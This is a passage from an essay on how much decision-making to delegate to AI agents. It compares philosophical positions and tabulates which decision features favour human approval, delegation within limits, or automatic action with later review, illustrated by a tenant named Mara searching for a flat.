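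The three positions would often have the same implications in practice. All three could allow an agent to book viewings within Mara's limits, and none would support her handing over every decision in her life to an agent she barely knows. They differ when a system is reliable and well aligned and the question is what people should value. Herrmann and colleagues' calculation would then favour delegation, while Heidari and Mohseni would still want people to deliberate. Heidari and Mohseni's position is more convincing for shared decisions, because members of a group need to settle disagreements in a way they can all accept as their own. For a private choice, its strength depends on how much the person cares about making the choice themselves.

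### Matching the arrangement to the decision

These arguments make it possible to say which features of a decision favour which arrangement.

| Feature of the decision | Arrangement it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake would be grave or permanent, and refusing is cheap | A person approves each action, using independent information | One error caught can outweigh many needless refusals |
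| There are many similar cases, results are measurable and each mistake is small | Delegation within a mandate, with regular samples | The agent's accuracy counts most, and people can learn from its mistakes |
| Delay would itself cause the harm | Automatic action within preset limits, with review afterwards | Nobody could judge the case in time |
| The person wants to choose, or has not settled what she prefers | The agent searches and advises, and she decides | A good result would not replace her own choice |
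| The decision affects people who never chose the agent | Published rules and an appeal to a person who can change the result | Those people are owed reasons and a remedy |
| The agent's aims are uncertain | Narrow limits, or the person decides | A small chance of serious bias can dominate the expected loss |

Most decisions have several of these features, so the arrangement can change from one step to the next. Choosing a flat is personal and a lease is hard to undo, which are both reasons for Mara to give her approval before signing. A viewing takes little effort to book and is easy to cancel, so her agent can book one without asking her. At the letting agency, software could answer routine enquiries, while a person heard appeals from rejected applicants and decided on every eviction before it went ahead.

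The hardest cases are those in which decisions must be made too quickly for a human to approve them and mistakes would cause grave harm that later review could not undo. An agent can still be acceptable in these cases if people know enough to set safe limits in advance, as they may for software that brakes a car. If nobody knows what limits would be safe, keeping a human in the process would mainly provide someone to blame, and it is better not to give the agent the task.
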